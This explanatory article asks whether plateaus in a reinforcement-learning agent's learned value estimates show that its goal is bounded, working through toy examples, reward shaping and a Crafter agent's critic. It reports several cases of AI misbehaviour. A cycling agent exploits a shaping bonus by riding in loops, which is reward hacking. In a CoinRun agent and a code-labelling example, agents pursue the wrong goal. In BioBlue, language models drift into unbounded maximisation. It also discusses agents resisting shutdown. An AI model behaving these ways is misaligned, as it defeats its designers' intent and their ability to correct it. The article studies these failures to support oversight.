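# Plateaus in learned value estimates as evidence that an agent's goal is bounded

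## What would a plateau in an agent's value estimates show about its goal?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Reward is a number the agent receives as it acts, according to rules its designers set. For example, it might gain a point for picking up a coin and lose points for falling into a pit. Many such agents also learn to predict how much reward is still to come. Researchers call that prediction a value estimate.

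An agent's value estimates might indicate what kind of goal it has acquired. Some goals are bounded, meaning that there is a point at which the agent has enough of something. If an agent has such a goal, its value estimate should rise as it gets more of that thing and then level off at a plateau. Few experiments have directly tested whether plateaus correspond to bounded goals, and much of the relevant evidence comes from work done for other purposes.

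### Reward, value and the critic

At each step, an agent is in some state, which includes everything about its situation that affects what happens next, such as its position on a map and the contents of its inventory. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which may be zero. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, written π.

Later rewards usually count for less. The designers choose a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 written γ, and multiply a reward by γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the very next step counts as 10, the same reward one step later counts as 9, and one step after that as 8.1. The value function adds up all such future rewards. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, give the standard formula, which reads as follows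 when written out term by term:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots\big]$$

Here s is the state at time t, each R is the reward that arrives at the time in its subscript, and E is the average over everything that could happen if the agent starts from s and follows π. The sum includes only future rewards, so an agent that has already collected a great deal of reward but has none left to collect is in a state of value zero.

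In a large environment nobody can compute this function exactly, so designers train a neural network to approximate it. The network is the critic. A simple way to train it is to compare its prediction for a state with the discounted reward that actually followed, and to adjust the network so that the squared difference shrinks. In actor-critic methods a second network, the actor, holds the policy. When an action turns out better than the critic predicted, training makes the actor more likely to choose it again, and when it turns out worse, less likely. (The two are often separate outputs of a single network.)

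### Bounded and open-ended goals

A bounded goal is one that a finite amount of some quantity fully satisfies. It can be either a setpoint goal or a threshold goal. A setpoint goal is to hold the quantity at a target, such as keeping a living room at 20 °C, so too much is as wrong as too little. A threshold goal is to have at least the target amount, with indifference to anything beyond it. For example, a passenger who needs two pounds for the bus fare is no better able to make the journey with three. Under an open-ended goal, more is always better, as it is for a player trying to get as high an arcade score as possible.

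Psychology and neuroscience have a measure for setpoint goals called drive. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) describes it as the mismatch between an animal's current internal state and a stable one, with hunger as the simplest example. For a single quantity x with target x*, one can write the drive as |x − x*| raised to some power of at least 1. It is zero at the target and grows as x moves away in either direction.

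A goal with diminishing returns can look bounded on a graph even when it isn't. Suppose a goal measures value as the logarithm of the amount obtained. Going from 5 units to 10 then adds as much value as going from 500 to 1,000. Each further unit adds less than the last, so the curve soon looks almost flat, but the goal is open-ended because the total keeps rising without limit.

### The toy world and the inference

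A very small world is enough to state the idea exactly. An agent holds n units of something. At each step it may take one more unit or wait. Taking a unit carries no penalty, the supply never runs out, and the agent cannot put units back. After each step the environment gives a reward that depends on how many units the agent then holds.

The agent comes in two versions. One has the goal of holding 5 units, and its reward grows with each unit only up to the fifth. (This treats the goal as a threshold. If it were a setpoint, 6 units would be as bad as 4.) The other has the goal of holding as many units as possible, and its reward grows with every unit. Both versions maximise reward in training, but only the first can earn the highest reward available to it with a finite number of units.

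Now take each agent's critic, show it a series of states that are identical except for n, and record its output. The proposed inference rests on two predictions:

- If the goal is bounded, the learned value should level off at the target, here n = 5. For a setpoint goal it may fall again afterwards, since the agent is stuck with its surplus.
- If the goal is open-ended, the learned value should keep rising past 5 for as long as the series continues.

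An observer who finds a plateau beginning at 5 would then conclude that the agent's goal is bounded and that its target is 5.

Even if agents with bounded goals usually show a plateau, a plateau is evidence of a bounded goal only to the extent that it is rarer among agents with open-ended goals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine in ten bounded agents show a plateau, and that three in ten open-ended agents also do because of some quirk in their training. Finding a plateau then triples the odds that the goal is bounded. An observer who began at even odds would move from 50% to 75%, a real gain but far from proof. If plateaus were equally common in both groups, finding one would provide no evidence about the goal.

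### Why look inside the agent

Watching the agent's behaviour wouldn't distinguish the two versions up to the fifth unit, because both take a unit at every step. If every training episode starts from zero and lasts five steps, always taking a unit is the best policy under either reward, and we couldn't tell the two agents apart from any record of their training behaviour.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call this situation goal-environment ambiguity. They define a training environment as ambiguous between two reward functions if both make the same policies optimal under every condition that training includes. In their example, an agent is trained to label computer code as correct or incorrect. If a human engineer's labels are all right during training, the agent may learn to predict either correctness or what the engineer would write.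 These predictions differ only on code whose faults the engineer would miss. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method that doesn't favor any of the agents that perform optimally in training may produce one that pursues a badly wrong goal in new conditions. The proof doesn't show how often this would happen, and real training methods do favor some agents over others, so the wrong goal could turn out to be rare. But in the toy world, if the designers meant exactly 5 units, nothing in those five-step episodes would have ruled out an agent that goes on to 50.

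One could give the agent five units and see what it does next. This works well in a toy world, but less well where the target is more than a test can safely or cheaply supply. The result can also mislead, because taking units carries no penalty. A threshold agent that already has five might keep taking more out of indifference and look just like a maximiser.

Some researchers doubt that there are goals to find inside a network. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Neither kind of classifier could. The paper's explanation is that many arrangements of weights can realise the same goal, so no single arrangement identifies it. This seems a stronger objection to decoding goals from weights than to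 reading a critic. A critic outputs a single number, and its training fixes what that number is supposed to estimate, so an observer can plot it against n without decoding anything. The objection is stronger for systems that have no critic, where researchers must first find a value-like signal among a network's internal activations.

### Why the distinction matters

Much discussion of AI risk assumes an agent that maximises some quantity without limit, such as the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that turns everything within reach into paperclips. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Pihlakas and Three Laws (2025) argue that designers should instead model agents on living organisms. Through homeostasis, organisms keep temperature, food, water and much else within tolerable ranges, and both excess and shortage harm them.

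The proposal gives an agent many setpoint goals at once. Its score is the sum of the penalties for each goal, where a penalty is a weight times the squared distance from the target. With two goals, each with weight 1, missing one target by 4 units and hitting the other gives a penalty of 16, while missing both by 2 units gives only 8. The agent therefore does better by working on whichever goal is furthest from its target than by perfecting one and neglecting the rest. Pihlakas and Three Laws expect this to make agents safer in several ways. An agent asked for 100 paperclips would make about 100 and then stop, if its other goals were also near their targets. Extreme measures would rarely be worthwhile, since no single goal offers unlimited gains. And an agent that had stopped would have little reason to resist people changing its targets or switching it off.

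However, a bounded target does not by itself limit the effort an agent puts into it. An agent that must have 100 paperclips in a bin can nearly always make it slightly more certain that 100 are there, by counting them again or fortifying the bin. The post responds to the related case of endless safety checks by arguing that checking must also have diminishing returns. It concedes that subsidiary aims, such as accumulating money or building guarantees against future risks, could remain unbounded, and it lists combining bounded and unbounded goals as an open problem. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, questions another common assumption, that gaming a capped reward is not worthwhile for an agent.

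An AI system may also fail to follow a bounded goal it has been given. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in simple text simulations of 100 steps, with ten runs per model. In one simulation, the model had to keep a fluctuating level near a target. It earned one point for each unit it consumed, but when the level was more than 10 units from the target, it lost ten points for each unit of that distance. The models often managed well for tens of steps, but in some runs they then drifted into increasing a quantity without limit, although the scores they could see made this a losing strategy. Both models are far behind those of late 2026, and the researchers identified the patterns by reading logs, so we can't infer from this result how often current systems would fail. It does show that an agent can receive a bounded goal,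 describe it correctly, and still act for long stretches as if the goal were open-ended.

An older line of thought holds that maximisation makes intelligence possible. In *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems* (1972), Harry Klopf, a researcher at a United States Air Force laboratory, challenged the view that homeostasis is the goal of all animal behaviour. He defined a homeostat as a system that uses feedback to seek or maintain a steady state, and coined the word heterostat for one that seeks to maximise some internal variable. "Animals are not homeostats, they are heterostats," he wrote. He traced this to the single nerve cell, which in his theory adjusts its connections to get as much excitation and as little inhibition as possible. The maximum shifts as circumstances change, and living things seldom or never reach it.

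That theory was the starting point for a University of Massachusetts project that began in the late 1970s and led to much of modern reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021) summarise Klopf's later view as being that theories of homeostasis were too limiting to explain intelligence, because minimising deviation from a known operating point excludes open-ended objectives. They acknowledge that the contrast can look empty, since adding a minus sign turns minimisation into maximisation. A setpoint agent, for example, maximises the negative of its drive. The disagreement is about whether the quantity an agent maximises has a maximum that the agent can reach and can recognise in advance.

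Klopf proposed that homeostasis is a subgoal because an animal must keep its body in order before it can maximise anything. He used this to explain why animals work so hard at homeostasis if it is not their main goal, and it complicates the inference from plateaus. An agent like this could show a perfect plateau in the value of food while its main goal had no limit, just as a driver who wants to visit as many towns as possible has no use for more fuel than the tank will hold. The reverse can also happen, since an agent with a modest final goal may value money without limit as insurance. A plateau is therefore evidence about one quantity at a time, and an observer also has to know whether the agent seeks that quantity for its own sake or as a means to something else.

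### From the critic to the goal

Even for the right quantity, a critic's output is an estimate of reward under a particular policy. *TPPO* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason, explains that when a correct final answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the critic learns the probability that the current policy will go on to succeed from a given point. That target moves whenever training changes the policy. A curve of value against n thus reflects the designers' reward rule, what the agent currently tends to do, and the situations that training contained. If episodes last five steps and start from zero, training never includes 6 units, so the critic's output there is a guess, even though those short episodes were the reason for consulting it.

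An agent's goal is what its behaviour tends to bring about, including in situations that training never covered, and it need not match what the critic has learned. After training, the actor can choose actions without using the critic. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a mismatch between the two in CoinRun, a video game in which the designers intended the agent to reach a coin. In altered levels, the actor kept moving right, past a wall, although the critic's value estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall but had not yet passed it. Someone who looked only at those estimates would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

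## What shape does the value function of a bounded goal have?

As an agent gets more of something, the value function of a bounded goal can rise, fall or peak, and the value function of an open-ended goal can be completely flat. Some reward rules produce the predicted curves, in which a bounded agent's value levels off at its target and an open-ended agent's value keeps rising. Other rules lead to exactly the same behaviour but produce different curves. The shape depends largely on whether the environment rewards an agent for the amount it holds or for changes in that amount, and the toy world is small enough to show this with exact numbers.

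### Four reward rules in the toy world

Let γ be 0.9, and suppose that each agent follows its best policy. The open-ended agent then takes a unit at every step. Its designers could reward it in either of two ways:

- Acquisition reward: the agent earns 1 for each unit it takes. From any starting point it expects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.
- Holding reward: after every step the agent earns as many points as it then has units. Starting with n units, it earns n + 1, then n + 2, and so on, and the discounted total is 10n + 100.

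The agent with a target of 5 takes units until it has five and then waits. It too could learn from either of two rules:

- Distance penalty: after every step the agent loses one point for each unit between its new holding and 5. Starting with two units, it loses 2, then 1, then nothing, so its value is −2 − 0.9 = −2.9.
- Drive reduction: the agent earns a point for each unit by which a step brings it closer to 5, and loses a point for each unit by which a step takes it further away. Starting with two units, it earns 1 at each of the next three steps, so its value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.

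| Goal and reward rule | n = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, acquisition reward | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Open-ended, holding reward | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 |
| Target 5, distance penalty | −9.05 | −5.61 | −2.90 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Target 5, drive reduction | 4.10 | 3.44 | 2.71 | 1.90 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both rows for the target treat it as a setpoint. An agent with six units cannot put one back, so under the distance penalty it loses 1 at every step forever, giving a value of −10. (If it could discard a unit, its value at 6 would be 0.) Under drive reduction, an agent stuck at 6 gains and loses nothing more because its distance from the target no longer changes.

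Only the holding reward and the distance penalty produce roughly the curves that the plateau inference predicts. With the acquisition reward, the open-ended agent's critic gives the same output at every amount, so an observer could mistake the agent for one that always has enough. Such rewards are not unusual. For example, a game that awards a point for each coin collected uses one. With drive reduction, the bounded agent's critic is highest when the agent has nothing, so anyone who read the output as a measure of satisfaction would conclude that the agent wanted to have nothing.

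Even with the distance penalty, the plateau starts slightly below the target. The value is already 0 at four units, because the agent will take the fifth before the next penalty. If it could take two units per step, the plateau would start at three. A plateau of this kind starts where the agent can reach its target without further penalty, which may be some way short of the target.

The open-ended agent can also have the same values as the drive-reduction row. Suppose it earns 1 per unit acquired, as before, but only five units exist. With no units it expects five rewards, and with one unit it expects four. Its values for zero to five units are therefore 4.10, 3.44, 2.71, 1.90, 1 and 0, the same as those of the agent that wants only five. Its value reaches zero through exhaustion, meaning that no reward is left to collect, and it would take a sixth unit if there were one.

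### Why the curve can change while the goal stays the same

These pairs of reward rules are instances of a general result about reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learner whose main reward is rare. Shaping can go wrong. Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998 that an agent learning to ride a bicycle, which earned a bonus for progress towards its destination, learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus for ever. The following year Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential-based shaping, a form of bonus that rules this out. The designer picks a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state, and adds this amount to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

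$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

To see why this is safe, add up the bonuses along any path that starts in s₀ and goes on to s₁, s₂ and so on:

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Every term except −Φ(s₀) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum reduces to −Φ(s₀), provided the potential grows slowly enough for discounting to shrink the leftover term to zero. The total bonus therefore depends only on where the agent starts, and a cyclist who rides in loops collects no more of it than one who rides straight. Every policy's return from s falls by the same Φ(s), so the best policy remains the best, while the value function changes from V to V − Φ.

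Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) add a converse: if a bonus does not have this form, there is some environment that exploits it.

Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant doesn't change the best policy either. These two operations together turn each reward rule in the toy world into its partner. Take the holding reward, which pays n′ when the agent ends a step with n′ units. Multiply it by 1 − γ = 0.1 and shape it with the potential Φ = n:

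$$0.1n' + 0.9n' - n = n' - n$$

The result is the acquisition reward, which is 1 if the agent took a unit and 0 if it waited. The same two operations turn the value function, 10n + 100, into 0.1 × (10n + 100) − n = 10 at every n.

For the bounded agent, write d for the distance from 5 before a step and d′ for the distance after it. The distance penalty pays −d′. Multiplying by 0.1 and shaping with Φ = −d gives

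$$-0.1d' - 0.9d' + d = d - d'$$

which is the drive-reduction reward. The new value function is 0.1 times the old one plus the distance from the target. With no units, that is −0.905 + 5, or 4.10, and with six units it is −1 + 1 = 0.

Because Φ can be any function of the state, a designer could give the critic nearly any shape without changing the agent's goal. The slides from Brown University recommend a potential close to the optimal value function, since this draws early exploration towards good states. A potential exactly equal to that function makes the new value zero everywhere. With the holding reward shaped this way, the agent earns nothing when it takes a unit and loses 10 whenever it waits. Its critic outputs 0 at every n, although the agent still accumulates units without limit.

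A designer can also give an open-ended agent the same plateau that an observer would look for in a bounded one. One way is to start from the acquisition reward and let Φ be minus the number of units held, counting no more than five. The combined rule pays 0.1 per step for each of the first five units in hand, plus 1 for every unit acquired beyond the fifth. The value rises by 1 per unit, from 10 with no units to 15 with five, and then stays at 15, even though the agent never stops taking units. Such a rule is unlikely to arise by accident, so it is less of a worry than the flat line, which comes from the simplest way of scoring a game.

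Two agents can even behave identically throughout training and end up with different value estimates. Many agents store a Q-value for each state and action, which is the return they expect if they take that action and then follow their policy. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives shaping rewards based on a potential function Φ with one that receives none but whose Q-values start out equal to the potential. The two learners make the same updates throughout learning, and under a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable, but their Q-values differ by Φ(s) in every state s.

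### Reward as the reduction of a drive

Drive reduction is more than a convenient example, because it is the basis of the main theory that connects homeostasis with reinforcement learning. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, set out to explain where an animal's rewards come from, which ordinary reinforcement learning leaves to the designer. They represent the animal's internal state H as a point with one coordinate for each regulated quantity, such as glucose or body temperature. The setpoint H* is another point in the same space, and the drive D now combines the deviations of all the quantities:

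$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^{a}\Big)^{1/b}$$

Here a and b are free parameters. When both equal 2, the formula gives ordinary straight-line distance. The reward for an outcome is the drop in drive that it causes, which is D before the outcome minus D after it.

Their central result is that an animal which maximises discounted reward of this kind also minimises its discounted deviations from the setpoint. The proof writes out the total reward and regroups it. With D₀ as the starting drive and D₁, D₂ and so on as the drives after each step, the total is

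$$(D_0-D_1)+\gamma(D_1-D_2)+\gamma^2(D_2-D_3)+\dots = D_0-(1-\gamma)\,(D_1+\gamma D_2+\gamma^2 D_3+\dots)$$

D₀ is fixed, so the agent can raise the total only by lowering the discounted deviation, which is the sum in the last bracket. The same relation links the two bounded rows of the toy world. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, also note a connection between homeostatic reward and reward shaping.

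The equation also caps the return at D₀, however long the agent lives, because drive is never negative. An agent that starts five units short can get a return of at most 5, and at γ = 0.9 the best policy gets 4.10. The agent cannot gain by making itself hungry in order to eat, because a step away from the target gives a reward of −1 and the step back adds only 0.9 after discounting. An open-ended agent with an acquisition reward also has a finite return, 10 in the toy world, but only because of discounting.

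Keramati and Gutkin prove the equivalence only for γ below 1. Without discounting, the intermediate drives cancel and total reward depends only on the starting and final states, so an animal could starve for a month without reducing its total reward if it ended up well fed.

The parameters a and b affect how much each unit is worth on the way to the target. If a is 4 and b is 2, the drive for a single quantity is the square of its distance from the target, so an agent that starts five units short and takes one unit at a time earns rewards of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The reward also depends on the agent's other needs. An agent three units short of food earns 5 from one unit if it lacks nothing else, but only about 1.9 if it is also four units short of water. The size of a reward is therefore a poor measure of how much an agent wants something, unless an observer keeps its other needs constant.

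A setpoint can also produce a peak in the reward for a single outcome as its size varies. Suppose the setpoint is five units, the agent has three, and the reward is the reduction in distance from the setpoint. Receiving one unit then gives a reward of 1, two give 2, three give 1, four give 0, and five give −1. Keramati and Gutkin contrast this inverted U with older models, in which reward rises in proportion to the size of the outcome. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023) apply the theory to rats' appetite for salt in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*. They point out that in the model, anything consumed exactly at the setpoint has a negative reward.

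Bonuses that don't come from a potential can move the target. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a constant T to the reward for each portion of very palatable food, however full the animal is. They show that when the drive is the squared distance from the setpoint and a portion contains K units, the animal behaves as if its setpoint were higher by T/(2K). In the toy world, with K = 1 and T = 4, an agent whose drive is lowest at 5 would stop at 7 instead.

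With plain distance the effect can be worse. A bonus of 2 per unit outweighs the loss of 1 for each unit past the target, so the agent never stops. Its value falls to 10 at n = 5 and stays there for every larger n. An observer would see a plateau starting exactly at the designers' target, even though the agent had become open-ended.

In Keramati and Gutkin's original model, the internal state changes only when the agent acts, so the agent needs to reach its setpoint only once. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, let the agent's stores run down and treat time as continuous. Value is the current drive plus ln γ times the discounted future deviation. For γ = 0.9, ln γ is about −0.105, so the formula nearly matches the discrete-time one. An agent at its setpoint has no current drive, and any future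 deviations make its value negative, so its critic's estimate need not settle at a constant level even when the agent is regulating itself as well as it can.

### The action gap

Shaping can alter the whole curve, so a better test uses the action gap. This gap is the estimated return from taking one more unit minus the estimated return from leaving it, assuming the agent follows its best policy afterwards. A potential lowers both returns by the same Φ(n), so shaping doesn't change the gap.

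Under the distance penalty, for example, an agent with four units loses nothing more if it takes the fifth, but loses 1 if it waits a step before taking it, so the gap is 1. An agent with five units loses nothing if it waits, but loses 1 at every step from then on if it takes a sixth, so the gap is −10. A threshold goal penalizes only a shortfall, so beyond five units the agent has no reason to prefer either action.

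| Goal and reward rule | n = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, acquisition reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Open-ended, holding reward | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Setpoint 5, distance penalty | 4.10 | 3.44 | 2.71 | 1.90 | 1 | −10 | −10 |
| Setpoint 5, drive reduction | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.10 | −1 | −1 |
| Threshold 5, shortfall penalty | 4.10 | 3.44 | 2.71 | 1.90 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

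The rules within each pair now differ only by a factor of 10, which comes from the rescaling by 0.1. The gap is positive at every amount for the open-ended goal, turns negative at 5 for the setpoint goal, and drops to zero at 5 for the threshold goal. The test also identifies the agent with the artificial plateau as open-ended, since its gap is 1 at every n, and it distinguishes a real maximiser from a threshold agent that keeps taking units because it is indifferent.

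A critic that outputs only V does not supply the gap by itself. An observer has to add the immediate reward for each action to the discounted value of the state it leads to:

$$\text{gap}(n) = [r_{\text{take}} + \gamma V(n+1)] - [r_{\text{wait}} + \gamma V(n)]$$

With the acquisition reward, the two V terms cancel and the whole gap comes from the immediate rewards. Someone who compared only the critic's outputs for n and n + 1 would wrongly conclude that the agent was indifferent. Comparing learned action values avoids this problem because they include the immediate reward.

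The sign of the gap is a reliable guide only in a world as simple as this one, where units are permanent, always available and carry no penalty. Suppose an agent earns the natural logarithm of its holding after every step, an open-ended goal with diminishing returns. With no penalty for acquiring units, its gap is about 2.1 when it holds one unit and about 0.09 when it holds a hundred. The gap never reaches zero, but an estimate with an error of 0.1 could not distinguish 0.09 from zero. If acquiring each unit also reduces its reward by 0.5, the agent stops at 20 and its gap turns negative there, though a larger holding would still earn it more. Duriez and colleagues' model includes a penalty of this sort for approaching a drinking tube and drinking from it.

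The gap can also be positive at a setpoint if the agent expects to lose some of what it has. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which rats received ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after the same cue each day. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent that earned drive-reduction reward learned the same response. Its temperature was exactly on target when the cue came, but warming up was still the better action.

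### What the action gap leaves undetermined

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Its theorems also limit what we can learn from the action gap, because in softmax, a common model of behaviour, an agent's choices depend only on the gaps. The agent picks each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of that action's value. With two actions, it takes the unit 73% of the time if the gap is 1, 50% if the gap is 0, and 27% if the gap is −1. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that a change in reward that shifts the values of all actions in a state equally leaves the policy unchanged.

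*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the resulting theorem, that an expert's behaviour identifies the reward for each state and action only up to potential-based shaping, "regardless of how rich the data is". *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general states and actions, and describes the undetermined part in terms of advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average in the same state. Shaping terms are exactly the rewards that give every action an advantage of zero under every policy. The ambiguity is mostly harmless for this purpose, because the undetermined part of the reward doesn't affect what the agent should do in that environment.

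The shape of a value curve is therefore partly a matter of convention. Researchers can choose one reward function from each equivalent set by imposing a rule, such as that waiting always earns zero. In the toy world, this rule turns the holding reward into a reward of 10 per unit acquired, and the open-ended agent's value becomes 100 at every n. It also turns the distance penalty into ten times the drive-reduction reward, so the bounded agent's value slopes down from 41 to 0. The bounded agent now has the sloping curve and the open-ended agent has the flat one, which is the reverse of the original prediction.

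Knowing more about the reward can restore that prediction. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, a reward that depends only on the current state is identifiable up to a constant if only a constant potential could shift the values of all actions equally. The toy world meets this condition because waiting leads to n and taking leads to n + 1, so the potential would have to be the same at n and n + 1, and hence at every amount. An observer who knows that the agent's reward depends only on its holding can therefore take the value curve at face value, if the critic is accurate.

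Chance creates another ambiguity, which bears more directly on what the agent wants. Suppose that an attempt to take a unit succeeds half the time. One agent gets a reward of 2 for each unit it takes, and a second gets a reward of 1 for each attempt, successful or not. The average reward per attempt is 1 in both cases, so the two agents have identical action values and gaps. If the supply then jammed so that every attempt failed, the first agent's gap would fall to zero once it had learned of the change, while the second agent's gap would stay at 1. Before the jam, both agents had a positive gap at every n, although only the first had an open-ended goal about units.

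Testing an agent in more than one setting can resolve some of this ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that if an agent's choices include some randomness, as in the softmax model, an observer can recover its reward up to a constant from its behaviour under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. In the toy world, the drive-reduction reward and one tenth of the distance penalty give identical gaps at γ = 0.9, but a second discount factor can separate them. At γ = 0, where only the next reward counts, an agent with no units has a gap of 1 under drive reduction and 0.1 under the scaled penalty.

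No amount of such data covers situations that never occur. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also lists changes to the reward for events of probability zero among the changes that behaviour cannot reveal. In the toy world's five-step training episodes, for example, any reward for holding six units is consistent with what the agent did. An observer who stops measuring too early has the same problem. An agent with a distance penalty and a target of 60 has a gap of 9.98 when it holds nothing and 9.85 when it holds 20, compared with a constant 10 for an open-ended agent with a holding reward. The difference would become hard to miss only at about 50 units, where the first agent's gap is 6.5.

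## How is a critic tested for a plateau, and what has the test shown?

An observer can test a real critic in the same way as the toy world's critic, with a quantity sweep, which means showing it states that differ only in the amount of one quantity. No published study appears to have run a full sweep on a trained neural-network critic and checked whether the curve levels off. The closest is Naderi and colleagues' study of an agent that plays Crafter, a survival game. The critic's estimates fell towards zero as the game's rewards ran out, and nearby water raised them more when the agent was thirsty. Both results look a little like an agent having enough, but both could occur even if the agent's goal had no limit.

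### The quantity sweep

A full sweep has six steps:

1. Choose a quantity that appears in the critic's input, such as the number of coins the agent holds.
2. Collect a few thousand base states from recordings of the agent at work, some early in an episode and some late.
3. In each base state, set the quantity to 0, 1, 2 and so on, leave the rest of the input alone, and record V each time.
4. Measure the action gap at each amount. To do this, load the edited state into the simulator and run one step in which the agent takes a unit and another in which it waits. Then calculate the gap from the two rewards and the values of the two resulting states.
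5. Fit several curves to the results, and see which one best predicts base states that played no part in the fitting.
6. Report how many individual base states follow the average curve.

Four curves cover the main possibilities:

| Curve | Formula for V at amount n | What it would suggest, if the reward depends on the amount held |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | a + bn | Open-ended goal |
| Logarithmic | a + b ln(n + 1) | Open-ended goal with diminishing returns |
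| Levelling | a + b × (n or c, whichever is smaller) | Threshold goal, or a setpoint goal if the agent can shed its surplus |
| Peaked | a − b × (distance of n from c) | Setpoint goal |

The levelling and peaked curves have an extra parameter, c, which makes them more flexible, so step 5 compares the curves on fresh states. A good fit alone is weak evidence of a plateau. For amounts from 0 to 9, a levelling curve with c = 6 explains about 95% of the variation in a purely logarithmic curve, so an observer who tried only the levelling curve would see a convincing plateau where none exists. The two curves are easier to tell apart at larger amounts, because ln(n + 1) doubles between n = 9 and n = 99 while the levelling curve stays flat.

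An average over base states can also mislead, because its curve may not match the curve in any single state. Suppose value levels off at 3 units in half of the states and at 7 units in the other half. The average then rises steadily up to 3 units, half as fast from 3 to 7, and not at all after that. This looks like diminishing returns, although no single state has them. If value instead keeps rising in half of the states and falls equally fast in the rest, the average has a plateau even though value doesn't level off in any state.

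The observer also has to decide in advance how small a change counts as flat, because a neural network almost never gives exactly the same output for two different inputs. A small fraction of the value of a single reward would be a reasonable threshold.

The way the input represents an amount can also bend the curve. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) presents a fast rewrite of Crafter and a larger game based on it. In the larger game, the network receives one-tenth of the square root of the number of items held. Going from no items to one raises this input by 0.1, but going from eight to nine raises it by only 0.017. A critic whose output was proportional to the input would therefore show diminishing returns, whatever the agent's goal. For this reason, it is worth plotting V against both the encoded input and n.

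### The Crafter agent and its rewards

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a simplified, two-dimensional relative of Minecraft. The player explores a randomly generated map, gathers materials, makes tools and fights off monsters. The player also has levels of health, food, water and rest. The last three run down over time, and when any of them reaches zero, the player starts to lose health. An episode ends when health reaches zero or after 10,000 steps.

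The game has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, drinking, making a stone pickaxe and mining a diamond. Each earns a reward of 1, but only the first time the player completes it in an episode. The player also gains 0.1 for each point of health it recovers and loses 0.1 for each point of damage. Food, water and rest earn nothing directly, apart from the achievements for the first drink, the first meal of each kind and the first time the player wakes up.

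Naderi and colleagues trained one agent on the rewrite of the original game, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method, with a discount factor of 0.99. Training ran for 100 billion steps, but they studied the network after 10 billion, when improvement had begun to slow. By then the agent completed 20 of the 22 achievements in more than 90% of episodes. The exceptions were mining a diamond and eating a plant, which the agent must first grow. They then recorded 10,000 new episodes, about 9.4 million steps in total, from which to draw base states.

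The researchers test whether the critic ranks states in the expected order. They make several edited copies of each base state and use the rules of the game to work out which copies should have higher values. The critic succeeds on a base state only if its outputs follow the whole ranking, and the success rate is the share of base states on which it succeeds. In one test, they took states in which the agent was about to eat a ripe plant and replaced the plant with an unripe one. The critic gave the ripe version a higher value in 1,870 of 1,883 states (99.3%). In another test, value should be higher with a diamond in view and an iron pickaxe in hand than with either alone or neither, because the player can't mine a diamond without that pickaxe. The critic's values followed this ordering in 95.6% of states.

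These results are a good reason to take the critic seriously, since its output depends on what the agent can do with an object and not just on whether the object is there. But checking for an expected ordering can't detect a plateau, because it tests only the direction of a difference, and any increase passes, however small.

### Value falls as the rewards run out

Naderi and colleagues plot the critic's output over one complete episode. It starts high and drops quickly as the agent collects achievements. By step 300 the agent has nearly every achievement except the diamond, and the value is close to zero. It stays there until around step 610, when it rises briefly as the agent finds a diamond.

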